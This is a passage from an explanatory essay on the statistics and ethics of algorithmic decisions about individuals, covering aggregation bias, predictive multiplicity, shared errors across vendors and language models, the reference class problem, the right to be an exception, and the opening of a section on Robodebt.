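The table also combines people for whom the same record may mean different things. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) use the term aggregation bias for the harm caused by fitting one model to groups in which inputs relate to outcomes differently. Their example is diabetes, which doctors diagnose and monitor with HbA1c, a blood measure of recent sugar levels. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. A single model that predicts complications may therefore not be the best one for any group, even if the training data include equal numbers from each.

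A hypothetical clinic has 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B, and test readings in each group are spread evenly between 5 and 9. People in A are ill if their reading is above 6.5, and people in B if it is above 7.5. If the clinic uses one cutoff for everybody, the cutoff with the lowest overall error rate is 6.5. It correctly classifies everyone in A but wrongly diagnoses the 50 people in B whose readings lie between 6.5 and 7.5. Accuracy is 95% overall but 75% in group B.

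Recruiting more patients from group B does not solve this. With 500 in each group, every cutoff from 6.5 to 7.5 produces 125 errors. At 6.5 they all fall on healthy people in B, at 7.5 they all fall on ill people in A, and at 7 they are split between the groups. Average loss is the same throughout that range, so it cannot help the clinic choose a cutoff. Using a separate cutoff for each group would remove all the errors, but the clinic would have to know which group each patient belongs to. Suresh and Guttag note that making predictions independent of group membership, a popular idea of fairness, does not address aggregation bias. They do not measure how many patients a single diabetes model would misjudge, and real groups overlap far more than A and B do.

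An average can also hide errors on a small group. Suresh and Guttag mention the *Gender Shades* study of face-analysis software, which found that dark-skinned women appeared in 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard test sets. A system could fail on all of those images and still score above 92% on either set.

### Equally accurate models with different victims

Breaking results down by group would not tell Joan whether a different, equally good model would have cleared her. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun study this problem in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). They define predictive multiplicity as the existence of several models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions about the same people. Their smallest example has 100 people, each with two yes-or-no facts on record. The table shows the true answer for each kind of person and the predictions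 of four models, with errors in bold.

| Two facts on record | People | Truth | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 25 | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| no, yes | 25 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| yes, no | 25 | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| yes, yes | 25 | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

All four models are linear, meaning they add up weighted facts and apply a cutoff. No linear model can get more than 75 of these people right. Each of the four gets a different 25 wrong, so whoever chooses the model also chooses which people it will be wrong about.

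Marx and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight datasets about American defendants and prisoners, including ProPublica's COMPAS data. For each dataset, they found the linear model with the fewest errors. Then, for each person, they searched for the most accurate model that gave that person the opposite prediction. If that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's, the person's prediction depended on the choice of model. They call the share of such people *ambiguity*. A second measure, *discrepancy*, is the largest share of predictions that would change if an agency replaced its model with another of nearly equal accuracy.

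Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction depends on which of the near-best models is used, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In the COMPAS data on rearrest it was 44%, and one rival model reversed the predictions for 17% of people. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. On the rearrest data, 102 of the near-best models were also within a point of the best on the fairness test, so choosing the fairest did not settle which model to use.

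The 44% figure counts a person if even one near-best model disagrees, and an analyst would never come across most of those models. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models with standard software, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They rightly conclude that quick checks can detect multiplicity but cannot rule it out, though the lower figures may be a better guide to how often ordinary practice leaves a person's outcome to chance. The best models in these datasets were also wrong about a third of the time. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance. If the best model errs on 2% of people and the tolerance is one percentage point, discrepancy is therefore at most 5%.

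Two models can make the same yes-or-no predictions but give the same person different risk scores. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models classify all 400 points of an artificial dataset identically, but one gives a certain point a risk of 9.3% and the other 40%. At Joan's agency, where the cutoff is 15%, a claimant would keep the money with the first score and lose it with the second.

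### When every system fails the same person

The choice of model matters more when many organisations choose the same one. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with software, and each wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones. If their errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance ($0.1^{10}$) of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same software and it treats the same application in the same way, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, each employer would measure the same 10% error rate.

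Sharing of this kind is common because, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes, few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Their mathematical model shows that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each organisation would have used alone. Their concern was mainly the employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the applicants and introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it with a ratio:

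$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

The $f$s are the failure rates of the separate systems. $H$ is 1 if their errors are independent, and a billion for ten employers who share their software.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data raises $H$. They trained models on German credit records and American census data for two or three related tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. The models for the different tasks were trained either on the same sample of people or on separate samples of equal size. Sharing a sample generally increased the number of people whom every model got wrong, although the error rates in the two conditions were nearly identical. On the census data, $H$ was close to 1 when they calculated it by racial group and clearly higher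 when they calculated it by individual, so a comparison of racial groups would have missed most of the effect.

Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed results. For pictures of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models that all started from CLIP, a widely used image model. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an existing audit of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The audit covered three systems each for recognising spoken commands, reading emotion from faces and judging the sentiment of a text. On recordings of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7%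 of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, the three systems were all wrong more often than independent errors would predict.

Some shared failures are unsurprising, because a mumbled digit is hard for any system. Toups and colleagues found more shared failures on pictures that human annotators disagreed about, but also some on pictures that nearly all annotators labelled alike. To explain the whole pattern by difficulty, they had to assume that about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times harder than average. The items are also recordings, pictures and texts rather than people, and a person whose digit is misheard can usually repeat it. The results show that vendors share errors, but not how many people end up with no product that works for them.

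A system's average error rate can fall without reducing the number of cases that every system gets wrong. The audit tracked systems from 2020 to 2022. On average, items that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of those a system could have improved on, but only 10% of those it did improve on. Amazon's error rate on one set of reviews fell by 2.5 points in a year. The new version corrected 78 of the reviews that all three systems had misjudged, but it also made errors on 78 others that left them misjudged by all three.

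They also compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The doctors' errors coincided more than the models' did, so replacing people with software does not always make errors more uniform. The overlap in errors varied with skin tone only for the models. On the darkest skin, both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often.

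### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without a job?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that critics have exaggerated the danger, although Raghavan co-wrote both the 2021 paper on monoculture and the proposal for a right to be an exception. They object that examples like the ten employers assume every applicant who scores above a fixed threshold gets a job. On that assumption, more varied software means more hires. But real employers have a limited number of posts. If 100 people compete for 90 posts, ten go without whether or not the firms share software. When firms do share it, the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next, whereas varied software can leave out someone whom every firm ranks second. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to examine.

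This is a good correction to the arithmetic for jobs. It does not settle whether the ten who miss out are the right ten, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that many different algorithms can together pick better candidates than one comparable algorithm. The correction also depends on a fixed number of places. If all three available systems miss a melanoma, no other patient benefits. A benefits office that wrongly refuses one claimant does not have to pay another instead.

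### Shared mistakes in language models

Buying from different vendors may not protect employers from this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers by more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, whose questions each have three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Part of the agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are tempting, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

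Shared errors also distort the averages. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and a grader that makes the same mistake counts the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. When they instead gave each firm one post to fill, the comparison reversed, much as Hedden and Raghavan would expect. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all firms used the same model, because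 the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The two results are compatible because one applicant can take interviews at all 20 firms but accept only one job.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked which stage of development makes language models alike. They tested two versions of ten open models from ten companies: the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the post-trained model, which the company has trained further to follow instructions. Each model chose which of two invented candidates to interview, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest race, sex and age, and counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other one. If every model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen about 1% of the time. It happened 5.6%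 of the time with the base models and 17.3% of the time with the post-trained ones.

Most of the rise seems to come from better judgement, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience and so agreed more about who was stronger. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. The profiles were short lists of traits, and the models were small enough to run on one chip, so the exact rates may not carry over to the products employers use.

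Employers rarely share data on real applicants, so evidence is scarce. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses the first dataset that follows the same people across several employers, all clients of the vendor pymetrics. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, even though different positions could use different pymetrics models. That share is hard to interpret without the rejection rate, because independent decisions would also shut out 4% if each position rejected about 72% of its applicants. In a simulation where everyone applied everywhere, every applicant was recommended by at least one pymetrics model. Whether people are shut out therefore depends partly on where they apply, which an employer cannot see.

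### What reporting would reveal, and what it would cost

| What the average conceals | What would reveal it | What it requires | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people flagged are innocent | All four counts in the error table | Checks on a random sample of unflagged people | Officials investigate people whom nobody suspects |
| The model suits one group badly | Error rates for each group | A record of each person's group | The organisation holds sensitive facts, and small groups may be identifiable |
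| The prediction depends on the choice of model | Ambiguity and discrepancy | Computing time | Almost none |
| Every system fails the same person | The share of people failed by all systems | Outcomes linked across organisations, or shared test cases | High for linked outcomes, low for test cases |

The first of these takes more work than it seems to. Like Joan's agency, the tax authority can find the evaders it missed only by checking people it did not flag, and a random audit of 1,000 of those people would find about one of the 100 missed evaders.

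Disaggregation, which means reporting a metric separately for each group, can be difficult because of privacy and because some groups are small. If the software wrongly flags 4 of 40 people in a group, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%. Suresh and Guttag leave the choice of groups to people who know the application. They want those affected to help choose the metrics, because the police may care most about missed offenders and a neighbourhood about wrongly flagged residents. Some useful breakdowns need no sensitive data. For example, Joan's agency could group claimants by how often they are paid, which it already records.

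Measuring multiplicity is probably the most useful check for the effort it takes. Marx and colleagues needed at most 18 hours on one processor for each dataset, and no new data about anyone. They want developers to report ambiguity as routinely as test error, and suggest that an organisation could give the favourable prediction to anyone whose result depends on the choice of model. Their exact method covers linear models. For more complex models, an analyst could retrain the model several times and compare the results, which would find some of the conflicting predictions.

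The people whom every system fails are hard to find, because no single employer can see the others' decisions, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that privacy rules may make it impossible to link one person's results across organisations. A list of applicants whom everyone has rejected would also resemble a blacklist, and employers would be tempted to consult it. Using test cases avoids these problems. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already put the same questions to many models, so their operators could publish how often the models fail on the same ones. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits across firms. An auditor who put the same thousand invented résumés through every vendor's software could estimate how many qualified applicants all of them reject, but could not tell a real applicant whether she is one of them.

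## Judging one person by statistics about others

Joan's score of 0.18 is in her own file, but it is based on what auditors found in other people's claims. The first question is what an official can learn about Joan from such a score, and the second is whether the official may act on it.

### One claimant, four risks

The 0.18 comes from comparing Joan with past claimants who had an earnings mismatch, a second adult at the address and recent changes to their details. Suppose the auditors had checked 200 such claims, and an analyst divided them further by age and pay cycle.

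| Past claims with Joan's three features | Claims | Overpaid | Share overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Claimant over 50 | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Claimant paid every four weeks | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Claimant over 50 and paid every four weeks | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Joan is 52 and is paid every four weeks, so she belongs in all four rows. With the cutoff at 0.15, she would lose the benefit under the first two rows and keep it under the last two. "Her risk is 30%" is true as shorthand for the second row, but as a statement about Joan alone it has no definite meaning until somebody explains why her age should count and her pay cycle should not.

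A reference class is the group of similar people whose record someone uses to estimate one person's probability. The difficulty of choosing that group is called the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces it to the logician John Venn and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named it. Doctors face it too, because valid prediction methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks (Stern 2010, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*).

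Each added detail makes the class more like Joan but weaker as evidence, because fewer past cases remain. The narrowest class here, the bottom row, holds ten people, and one overpayment in ten fits a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Adding one more fact, such as a son who sometimes sleeps on the sofa, might leave Joan in a class by herself, with no past cases to count.

### Whether a person has a risk at all

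A person may have no single true risk for statistics to estimate. The statistician Philip Dawid examines this question in *On Individual Risk* (2014) through the example of Sam, who may or may not die in the next twelve months. A life insurer can find people who match Sam on age, smoking, diet and exercise and use their death rate, but the rate depends on which facts the insurer matches. If the rate settled down as the insurer added more facts, the final figure might deserve to be called Sam's own risk. Dawid sees no good reason to expect this, and nobody could collect much evidence for it, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. In a footnote, he says outright that objective individual risks do not exist.

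Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main theories of probability have a version of this problem, including the theory that probability is a person's degree of belief as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. An official who treats 0.18 as the strength of her suspicion still has to decide which facts about Joan that suspicion should depend on. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) separates two questions in Hájek's argument: whether there is a fact about the right class, and whether anyone could find out what it is. According to the paper, Hájek thinks the second question will always remain, even if somebody answers the first.

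Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, make the more radical claim that no fixed probability distribution generates data about people. Researchers in machine learning usually imagine that every record is a random draw from such a distribution, like a spin of a roulette wheel, and that a good enough model with enough data would recover the true probability for each kind of person. Höltgen and Williamson compare the belief in such a distribution to Quetelet's belief in the average man.

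If three borrowers among millions share a very favourable profile and two of them happen to default, no sensible lender would take two thirds as the true default rate for that profile. The lender wants a pattern that holds across many borrowers, so it constructs the figure it assigns to these three.

They also trained models to predict income from American census data, once on the latest year and once on the latest four years. In the four largest states the two versions were about equally accurate, but for roughly a tenth of people the two predictions differed by at least 10%. The rival models that Marx and colleagues compared also gave conflicting results for the same person, but here the models differed only in how many years of data they were trained on.

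Someone who believes in true individual risks could accept all this and conclude only that we cannot measure them. At Joan's agency the belief makes little practical difference, because nobody can check the 0.18 against a true value. It matters more when officials defend a score. Höltgen and Williamson mention Austria's public employment service, which built a model to help allocate job training and told critics that it "follows the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Critics can't argue with "the real chances", but if there are none, the service has to justify its choice of facts, years and comparison groups, and critics can dispute those choices.

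### What calibrated scores can do

Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Nobody can say whether a 30% chance of rain was correct for last Tuesday, but people can check a year of forecasts. Scores are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that it rains on about 30 of every 100 days with a 30% forecast.

Dawid shows how to make a calibration test stricter. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Over the year she is perfectly calibrated. But if an examiner looks only at the odd-numbered days, it rained on all of them and her average forecast was 50%, so she fails. In the strictest version, the examiner may choose any set of days, such as the Tuesdays that followed two wet days, using only information the forecaster also had.

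Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their forecasts must converge. Group results therefore nearly determine the forecasts for individuals, but only in the long run. An agency could change the scores of a few people, including Joan, and still pass. The proof also doesn't show how to produce such forecasts, and a forecaster with more information would converge on different numbers.

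For a prisoner named Cain who is up for parole, he advises checking whether the assessor's earlier forecasts matched what happened in suitably chosen groups. If they did, he thinks we can have "some limited confidence" in the forecast for Cain. This modest conclusion is enough for many purposes. For example, Joan's manager can use calibrated scores to estimate how many overpayments 1,000 investigations will find, whether or not Joan has a risk of her own.

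*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats the reference class problem as no real problem, because different methods can be calibrated on different sets of people and one can choose a method expected to be calibrated on the sets of interest. That works for the manager, who is interested in the whole list of flagged claims. Joan would choose people paid every four weeks, and the proposal leaves open which of them gets to choose.

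Hu shows how much a person's estimated risk can depend on which group is used to judge them, even when a score is calibrated within each racial group. Writers on fairness often say that such a score means the same thing for everyone. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8, for an 80% risk, to equal numbers of people in eight groups defined by race, age and sex. Among people with an 8, the outcome occurs in 80% of Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, but in 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has an 8. Her risk is 80% judged by her race or age, 67.5% by her sex, and 70% by all three together.

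Designers could also calibrate the tool for sex, but someone could then find another group for which it is miscalibrated. Hu points out that only a tool that makes no mistakes is calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group consisting of the people a tool got wrong.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) offers a partial solution when two models disagree about one person. Group averages can be measured even though individual probabilities cannot, so data can show that a model is wrong. Suppose one model uses age and gives Joan a 30% chance of an overpayment, while another uses pay cycles and gives her 4%. An analyst could count the overpayments among everyone to whom the first model gives a much higher figure than the second. The count cannot match both models' predictions, so at least one model needs correcting.

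This method works well if the models disagree about thousands of people. In Joan's table they disagree this sharply about only ten, which is too few to tell. Höltgen and Williamson object that such methods assume unlimited new samples from a distribution that doesn't change, whereas the data may include nobody similar to a person with an unusual profile.

### Liability by arithmetic

Even if the agency's scores passed every test, acting against someone on a score alone might be wrong. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this for decades using a few invented cases. In one from 1977, by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them have paid. The organisers pick a spectator, A, and sue him for the price of a ticket, with no ticket stubs or witnesses as evidence. Hardly anyone thinks A should have to pay, even though there is a 50.1% chance that he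 got in without paying and civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

The blue bus case, based on a 1945 Massachusetts lawsuit, suggests that low probability is not the only problem with judging one case by statistics about others. A bus injures someone at night and drives off. In one version, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in town. In the other, a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue. The psychologist Gary Wells reported in 1992 that people judged the probability to be about the same in both versions, but were much more willing to make the company pay when a witness had identified the bus.

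One explanation is that the evidence from the fleet's size would be the same whichever bus was involved, whereas the witness's report depends, however imperfectly, on which bus was there. Similarly, the rodeo organisers would have the same case against every spectator, whatever he had done. DNA matches are also statistical evidence, but they may trouble people less because someone who was never at the scene would very probably not match.

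Another explanation concerns the consequences of the ruling. If A loses, so does everyone else, and the organisers collect again from the 499 who already paid. Nobody would then have a reason to buy a ticket. A judge who wanted only to minimise errors would accept this, because holding all 1,000 liable produces 499 mistakes and holding none liable produces 501.

Several legal scholars give a third reason, that a verdict based on statistics fails to treat the defendant as an individual. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) reports this view and notes that other scholars reject it.

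Joan's agency has a weaker case than the rodeo organisers, since its 18% is far below their 50.1%. Its best defence is that a flag is only a reason to look more closely, just as the organisers would surely be entitled to ask A whether he still had his ticket. This defence justifies a letter asking Joan for her payslips, but not stopping her rent money while she looks for them.

### The right to be treated as an individual

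The third reason rests on an argument that philosophers also apply to racial profiling and to discrimination in general:

1. People have a right to be treated as individuals.
2. Someone who judges a person by how similar people behaved treats that person as a specimen of a group.
3. Treating a person as a specimen is not treating that person as an individual.
4. So judging a person by other people's records wrongs that person, unless something weightier justifies it.

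Even people who object to judging a person by statistics about others allow exceptions. Viganò and colleagues cite the philosopher Sarah Moss's example of an emergency doctor, who should use statistics about a patient's race if doing so improves the chance of saving the patient's life. They add that facts about the person may be unavailable or too expensive to get.

In a 2011 article, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen takes treating someone as an individual to mean judging them accurately, with all the relevant information that one can reasonably get. On that reading the third premise is false, because the records of similar people are often relevant and an official who ignored them would be less accurate. Joan would still have a complaint, but it would be that the agency threw away a note about her son. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, notes that Lippert-Rasmussen is among those who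 doubt that failing to treat people as individuals is what makes discrimination wrong.

In Benjamin Eidelson's version, we should see people as partly the result of their own choices about how to live. By that standard, a score that uses only age or postcode is more clearly wrong than one that includes what a claimant has done. Joan's score falls in between. She chose to change her bank and her phone number, although neither choice has anything to do with honesty. But the second adult was recorded because a bank kept writing to her son at her address.

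Moss asks for less than either of them. Under her "rule of consideration", anyone forming a belief about a person should keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. An official can follow this rule and still use the score.

### Whether any judgement avoids generalising

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that anyone can be judged without generalising from other people. Binns illustrates the objection with an employer who rejects a smoker for a less qualified non-smoker, believing that smokers work less hard. A fairer employer might test every applicant. But a test also generalises, since it is useful only because people with high marks have usually done well in the job, and some who do badly on it would have been good workers. Likewise, a court believes the witness in the blue bus case based on how often such witnesses are right. If Schauer is correct, the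 smoker's real complaint is that the employer used a crude generalisation when a better one was available.

Viganò and colleagues reply that one can generalise about a person from her own behaviour as well as from other people's. To learn how a coin behaves, one can throw it a thousand times or throw a thousand similar coins once each. Similarly, an insurer could set a driver's premium from her own driving alone or from the accidents of people her age. They think the second method faces a moral objection that the first does not, since she is not to blame for how other people drive.

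Some generalisations concern only one person. We expect a friend who is always late to be late again, without needing data about anyone else. But few official decisions can draw on that much history about one person. If a driver has had one accident in ten years, an insurer can learn what that implies for next year only from other drivers. A court can't release the same defendant many times to see what he does. Viganò and colleagues accept that most predictions about people depend on other people's data.

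A better reply to Schauer concerns which facts can still change the result. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) discusses individual fairness, a standard in computer science that requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Binns points out that such a model still gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features. An older legal ideal, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* (justice in the particular case), instead requires the official to look at each case on its own terms, and allows kinds of information that no one planned for. A caseworker who hears about Joan's son also relies on generalisations, such as how often claimants make up sons. But she can take him into account, whereas the software has no field for recording him.

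A drawback of letting officials consider anything is that they will sometimes treat similar claimants differently. Binns notes that Aristotle held both that like cases should be treated alike and that one cannot always make correct general rules about human behaviour.

Better generalisations would probably not answer every complaint either. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) discusses a woman at a club who mistook the Black historian John Hope Franklin for an attendant because of his race. It suggests that she should have asked herself whether he was wearing a uniform or dinner dress. Schauer would say that she made a poor inference. But if nearly every Black man in the building that night had worked there, her guess would have been statistically reasonable and still insulting. Rejecting someone for smoking doesn't seem as troubling, so the wrong seems to depend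 partly on which group a person is sorted into and how others have treated that group.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan start from the fact that every rule learned from data gives the wrong result for some people, even if it works well on average. They describe four ways these exceptions arise, but do not ask decision-makers to stop generalising.

- **Sampling bias.** The data contain too few people of one kind, for instance a single patient with a rare condition.
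- **Limited model capacity.** The model is too simple for the pattern, like a straight line drawn through a curve.
- **Distribution shift.** The people being scored differ from those in the training data, as when a British court uses a tool built on American cases.
- **Partial observability.** The model lacks a fact that separates two kinds of people. A computer science department that looks only at degree subjects and grades may turn away a good applicant who learned the subject at work.

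Joan belongs under the last of these, so a larger sample would not help her.

Cen and Raghavan propose a right that forbids a decision-maker to harm someone based on a data-driven rule without first taking care to rule out that the person is an exception. The worse the harm would be, the more care the decision-maker must take. The right doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In their example, a judge who sentences by tossing a coin violates the right every time, even when the coin gives the right answer. A careful judge who turns out to be mistaken may not have violated it. The right can therefore apply even when no one can prove a mistake. For example, a defendant whom a judge has jailed until trial can't show that she would have come to court.

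Decision-makers have to consider three things. The first is individualisation, or how much of the relevant information about this person the rule uses. Using more information is usually better, but a model that looks for patients who had the same weight as this person at every year of life will find very few, just as the last row of Joan's table held only ten people.

The second is uncertainty, which has two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from things nobody can know at the time, such as whom a student will befriend at college.

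The more harm a decision could do, the more certain the decision-maker needs to be. In Cen and Raghavan's extreme example, someone must decide whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth could not justify the confinement.

Judging people as individuals has a legal precedent. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender's character and record before imposing the death penalty.

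Suppose a well-calibrated bail tool gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing her court date. If the judge detains everyone with that score, about 70 of every 100 people detained would have turned up. While she waits in jail, she may lose her job or home. The tool counts a hearing she missed last year but does not record that she was in hospital. The judge can learn this by asking her, though no question will reveal whether her bus will break down on the day. Detaining her on the score alone is unjustified because she would probably turn up, the harm is severe, and the judge could learn more by asking. The same score would justify sending her a text message the night before, because a needless reminder does no harm.

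A streaming service estimates that a viewer has a 30% chance of liking a war film, and shows it to him. He hates war films and scrolls past. The recommendation is wrong for him, which makes him an exception, but the harm is so slight that the service owes him almost no consideration. Cen and Raghavan avoid drawing a fixed line between kinds of decision. That seems wise, because the harm could be serious if the service guessed from his viewing that he was gay and filled the family television with matching suggestions.

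The same reasoning suggests that a cheap remedy would be for Joan's agency to keep paying her while she finds her payslips. Her score would still be 0.18, but she would lose only an afternoon to a wrong flag.

Cen and Raghavan give no formula for how much certainty a given harm requires, and say that measuring harm is beyond the scope of their paper. Leniency can also put other people at risk, as when a judge releases a violent man because he might be an exception. Cen and Raghavan recognise this: if a person invokes the right to be an exception after a decision, alongside existing legal rights to a review, the decision-maker could answer that a gentler decision would have done disproportionate harm to others. A professional who decides instead of an algorithm may also judge badly. Dawid warns that professionals are often very confident in their own judgement of individual cases when their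 forecasts are far from valid.

Cen and Raghavan would put the burden of proof on the decision-maker. They contrast this with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court upheld the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose judge had consulted a risk score. The company behind the score kept its method secret, but the court reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information that went into the report. Cen and Raghavan object that the court was satisfied with the tool's average accuracy and never asked whether the tool suited Loomis. A defendant can check that the tool has his age right, but he has no way to check whether data about thousands of strangers of that age are a good guide to him.

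### What people say about such decisions

Philosophers who defend the right to be treated as an individual often appeal to the intuition that it is wrong to judge people by others. Viganò and colleagues cite a study of public reactions as evidence that people share this intuition. For this study, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues brought 19 people into a laboratory in a British city and showed each of them 15 short cases. In each case, a computer had made a decision that disadvantaged someone, about a loan, a promotion, a car insurance premium, a seat on an overbooked flight or the freezing of a bank account. The participants thought aloud while they rated each decision.

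Most of the cases came with one of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What it told the person |
|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact counted for or against them |
| Sensitivity | How different a fact would have to be to change the result |
| Case-based | What happened to the most similar person in the data |
| Demographic | How often people of the same age, sex or job got each result |

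In a case-based example, an insurer refuses Sarah its cheapest premium because Claire, a past customer with a similar driving record, had an accident the following year.

Many participants objected to the use of statistics as such. One said of a decision, "This is just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another thought it unfair to judge a man by comparing him with others, because "he isn't the same person". Some were more comfortable when the evidence came from the person's own past, and one accepted that a man with existing debts was refused a loan. Others saw no injustice in the decisions, or thought it odd to ask whether a computer had been fair.

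Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people, in five groups of 65, rated 12 cases each. Four of the groups each saw one kind of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. The kind of explanation made little difference, with significant effects on only two of the ratings. In the second, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each with a different kind of explanation. This time the kind of explanation mattered. People thought worse of case-based explanations, most consistently in comparison with sensitivity explanations, which told the person what to change. The demographic explanation, which most literally reduces a person to a percentage, was not consistently rated worse in this way.

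The experiments leave open the central question of whether people mind a computer's generalisation more than a clerk's, because the control group got no explanation and nobody saw a human official make the same decision. Every case ended badly, so some participants may have been objecting to the outcome itself. The cases were also invented, the laboratory participants came from an affluent university city, and none of the people in the stories could appeal. Viganò and colleagues rely on the contrast between a person's own record and other people's, but this contrast comes from remarks by a few of the 19 people in the laboratory, and Binns and colleagues do not count how many shared it. A better test would show two groups the same refusal with the same reasons and tell one group that a loan officer had decided and the other that a computer had.

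## Robodebt and the 2020 A-level grades

Two governments have each used a statistical method on hundreds of thousands of people, then dropped it because it gave many of them the wrong result. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia calculated welfare recipients' debts by averaging their earnings over time, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. In August 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, gave school leavers A-level grades that depended partly on how earlier students at the same school had done. Most English universities make their offers conditional on A-level grades.

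The objection that it is wrong to judge people by other people's records applies to the 2020 A-level grades but not to Robodebt, which used each person's own earnings and still produced a huge number of false debts.

### How averaging created debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on the recipient's earnings each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings, while employers report pay to the tax office, often as one total for the financial year. For years the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two and picked about 20,000 files a year with large mismatches. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, asked the employer for details.

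The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how the department began to treat the employer's total as enough proof of a debt. It wrote to recipients, telling them to explain any mismatch online. If someone did not reply, could not explain the mismatch, or agreed that the total was right, the software spread the total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

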